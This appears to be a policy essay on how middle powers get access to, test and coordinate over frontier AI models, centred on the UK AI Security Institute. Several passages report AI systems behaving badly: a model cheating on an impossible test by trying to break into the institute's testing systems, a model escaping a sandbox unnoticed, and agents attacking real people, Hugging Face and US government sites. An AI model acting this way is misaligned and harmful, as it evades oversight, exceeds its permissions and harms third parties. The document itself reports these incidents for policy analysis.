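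Britain's testers have deeper access than anyone else's, but they make recommendations rather than demands. On 12 October, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the practices that the institute thinks developers most urgently need. The institute hoped that these could later inform formal standards but said that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". This approach probably helps to keep developers cooperative. However, there is no public case of an ally using its access to change a binding American rule or stop a release.

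Forethought, a research organisation, proposes a more ambitious version of this strategy. Middle powers would secure access to American AI, build the factories, robots and power supplies that complement it, and leave frontier training to the United States. They would then use their influence to ensure that a superintelligence, if anyone builds one, would refuse to overpower them. Nobody has tried this. Checking a promise that the model would refuse would require knowing how its developer trained it, and at present even British testers mostly see just the finished model.

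### Would testers soften their findings?

A tester that depends on a developer for access to future models has a reason to be tactful when criticizing the developer's current model. Developers also seem to care what a tester can do with its findings. RUSI reports that they are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. An institute that gained legal powers might therefore lose some of the voluntary cooperation it has now.

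The UK's AI Security Institute shows little sign of going easy on the companies whose models it tests. On the day Anthropic launched Fable 5, a member of the institute's staff announced progress on breaking the model's safeguards. The December report included unflattering figures for both Anthropic and OpenAI, less than two months after news that Washington had restored early access. The institute's trends report also described a model that was given a test that a mistake had made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into the institute's testing systems.

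Other choices about what to disclose are harder to interpret. The newest model in the December report appears only under the codename Derwent. Ifeng reports that Derwent escaped the weakest sandbox unnoticed in 32% of attempts, and that the institute did not disclose who developed it. The first trends report covered more than 30 models but gave its results only in aggregate, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). In 2024, the institute tested Claude's abilities in biology but did not publish the findings.

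Each decision has an innocent explanation. Derwent may be an unreleased product, aggregate figures are a normal way to show a trend, and detailed biology results could help someone make a weapon. The decisions therefore do not show that the institute softened a finding to protect its access. But the full terms of that access are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer may delay or edit a report, and they would struggle to distinguish a softened report from one whose findings were mild to begin with. The institute could address this suspicion fairly easily by publishing, after each release, when it received the model, what it was allowed to test and any changes the developer requested.

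### Gaps in the tests

There is better evidence that withdrawing access leaves gaps, since allies that rely on British publications had no British test of Mythos 5.1 to consult in September.

The institute had also limited its own testing by pausing its riskiest cyber evaluations after its agents took sustained action against real people during a cyber test. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it could resume most testing only around 1 October, after it had tightened agents' internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. Even if Anthropic had supplied Mythos 5.1 in early September, the institute might not have been able to run its most demanding cyber tests. The pause does not explain any missing tests of the model's abilities in the life sciences.

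Missing a model also makes it harder to compare models over time. If testers examine models in July and November but not in September, they may see a jump in a dangerous ability without knowing when it happened or what changed in between. American testers can fill the gap for the US government, but allies benefit only if it shares the results. The harm done by the September gap is unknown, because nobody outside can say what a British test would have found.

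### New developers and Chinese models

States that fear a cut-off might build their own models, which would add competitors and make it harder to agree on restraint. In its account of the political reaction, RUSI reports that a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced in June that they would design Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". RUSI also expects poorer countries to put more effort into national and regional models, such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia.

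This movement began before the cut-off. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT in February, before Anthropic had even restricted Mythos Preview, and a region can want a model that handles its own languages well whether or not it fears the US government. These projects have not produced another frontier developer. An agreement to limit frontier development could exclude models that are well behind the frontier, so the projects have not yet made such an agreement harder to reach, but one that caught up with the frontier would.

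A common threshold that relied on developers restricting access would not cover copies of Chinese open-weight models that users had already downloaded. Singapore's national programme already builds on one such family, Alibaba's Qwen. If Washington frightens more countries into using these models, it will weaken controls that it may later want. But many users choose them because they are cheap or free, and there are no good figures on how many switched because of the cut-off.

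### A club of allies

Access arrangements favour America's friends, and China has promoted its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance*, a Lowy Institute article that Huxiu carried in Chinese, points out that a coalition of democracies would first have to decide who belongs. Whether to include Turkey and India is an obvious point of dispute.

Many other states are also absent from negotiations on AI rules. Schwab and colleagues report that eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 treaty on AI, but none was from Africa, or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia. Governments that had no part in writing a rule may be slower to enforce it, and a company could train or run a dangerous model in any country with enough computing power.

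Access is not the only cause of this. The United States and China were rivals before Anthropic restricted a model, and Washington would be very unlikely to give Beijing a tool for finding flaws in American software, even if it gave one to Britain. It is reasonable to deny China defensive access and reports of unrepaired flaws, but it makes much less sense to withhold test methods or a warning that agents built in a certain way tend to escape. Allied governments could share those with China at little risk, and Washington might share some of them in its direct talks with Beijing.

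### Decisions out of public view

RUSI's main objection concerns who makes the decisions. It uses the term "securitisation", from security studies, for the process by which people recast an issue as an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures and a narrower circle of decision-makers. Once officials treat access to a model this way, questions that would normally get a public debate move into classified lists and private letters. RUSI expects three results:

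- **Fragmentation.** Every developer and government defines its own levels of access. Even the EU's code of practice for developers asks them to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining it.
- **Exclusion.** Those outside the United States lose access or receive it late, and look for alternatives.
- **Capture.** A company that negotiates alone with its government finds it hard to refuse, so officials can shape its products and its list of customers.

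The events of 2026 fit the first two well. Allies have received different models at different times, and the conditions for becoming a "trusted partner" remain unpublished. Capture is harder to establish. Companies gave officials a say over their lists, but they also gained from it, because giving the government early access can help them win contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted the arrangement without saying publicly how much pressure they felt.

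RUSI accepts that some details must stay classified, but proposes that governments and developers agree now on a minimum they will disclose: a common vocabulary for levels of access, the criteria that trigger a review, and what an applicant must do to become trusted. Formal standards could follow. RUSI also asks whether a cyber review needs the 30 days that Trump's executive order allows for government review, or whether negotiators just settled on that figure. An ally could use the answer to plan its own tests.

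RUSI thinks a common standard would also make it easier for companies to resist political pressure, but that depends on who writes it. The document signed at the White House in September was a kind of common standard, and it created no outside authority. Treating AI as a security matter does not always keep findings secret. Britain put "security" in its institute's name in 2025, and the institute still published the December report.

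### Coordination without the United States

Middle powers could try to agree among themselves, and they already have more in common than one might expect. Schwab and colleagues compared twenty jurisdictions' rules on assessing risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of these areas. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and only five jurisdictions had more than one provision in each of the four areas.

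The rules also tend to apply too late. Prohibitions cover uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as their capabilities, so an authority usually has to wait for misuse before it can act. Most of the bodies in charge received their mandates before general-purpose AI was a legal category. According to Schwab and colleagues, governments have converged on the subjects they regulate but not on the force of the rules.

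Japan and the EU could close some gaps in incident reporting without American permission. Suppose the same AI agent breaks into a clinic in Osaka and a port in Rotterdam, and neither incident is serious enough to report. Schwab and colleagues found no mechanism for combining related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold, and no duty to report near misses. Japan and the EU could adopt a common form, require reports of near misses and compare them every week. They might then notice the pattern before the developer told anyone.

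People disagree about whether such rules would also change the models. In one view, which Schwab and colleagues report, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more documents. In the opposing view, the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, and signatories follow the code worldwide because separate versions for each market would cost too much. A third possibility, based on the case of Mythos, is that the developer keeps the model out of Europe.

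Some regional groups are putting AI rules into trade agreements, which gives the rules more force than a declaration because a country that breaks them can lose commercial benefits. Southeast Asia's ASEAN is doing this in its Digital Economy Framework Agreement, according to the Lowy Institute article that Huxiu carried. But ASEAN's members host no frontier developer, so their rules can more easily affect how people use a model than how a company trains it.

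According to Chatham House, middle powers face a choice between aligning with a superpower and coordinating with each other. Alignment can bring benefits but does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis, as the June directive showed nine days after the article appeared. Chatham House prefers coordination, in which middle powers would bargain as a group with companies that want trust and stability, set up private channels for use in a crisis, and strengthen the existing network of institutes so that it could respond to emergencies.

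Britain has tried to work with other middle powers while staying close to the United States, which a government can do as long as Washington doesn't make it choose. Britain's AI Security Institute records that it made an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May 2026, and that the UK government issued a joint statement with Germany on safe AI development in June. Ministers were lobbying Washington for access to frontier models at the same time. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, insisted that work with other middle powers should not weaken Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain to support cooperation among middle powers.

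### A coalition to restrain the superpowers

Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, make the most radical proposal. They want middle powers to sign a binding agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, without waiting for the United States or China. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and limit imports of AI services from them. If a country crossed agreed red lines, every member would apply the same penalties together, from tighter export controls up to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.

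The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. Together, the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, Australia and South Korea easily meet the first condition. But they have only about 9% of the world's people, so the coalition would also need India or several other populous countries. Their governments may see AI mainly as a chance to get richer.

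Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks the plan openly states what restraining a superpower would take, and that these requirements show why it won't happen. Members would have no way to back out gradually, and, as with a joint frontier model, Washington could reward a country for leaving. Those that stayed would face American retaliation and might lose the models their cyber agencies use. Dependence hinders this kind of coordination most, because the coalition would have to punish the country that supplies its members' defences.

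Leicht goes further and argues that such campaigns do harm. In his view, they lead American politicians to see AI safety as a foreign attempt to regulate American companies, and they tell other governments to sacrifice their own interests for a global mission. He thinks safety advocates should instead help middle powers withstand misuse and economic disruption. Trump's speech at the UN supports Leicht's view that the current administration will not accept outside control. The Paris pledge is slight evidence against his argument, because companies were willing to make a safety promise in an international setting, though the promise was voluntary.

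The proposal's supporters could reply that governments may change their minds after a serious accident. Chatham House also thinks states should prepare for an AI-driven crisis, because coordination may become possible only afterwards. The incidents of 2026 did not lead to a binding agreement. According to Görgen, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and, as the company later confirmed, accessed the websites of the US Commerce Department and the US financial markets regulator. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". Governments and companies responded with calls and pledges.

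Governments would have little time to design institutions during a worse incident. In 2017, a worm disrupted hospitals across England and infected over 200,000 computers worldwide before a researcher found a way to stop it. Chatham House concludes from such cases that governments need recognised technical experts, information they trust, and private channels to companies and to each other. It suggests Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host those channels. The experts would be much more useful in an AI crisis if they had already tested the model involved. For now, they can do so only if its developer lets them and the US government does not object.
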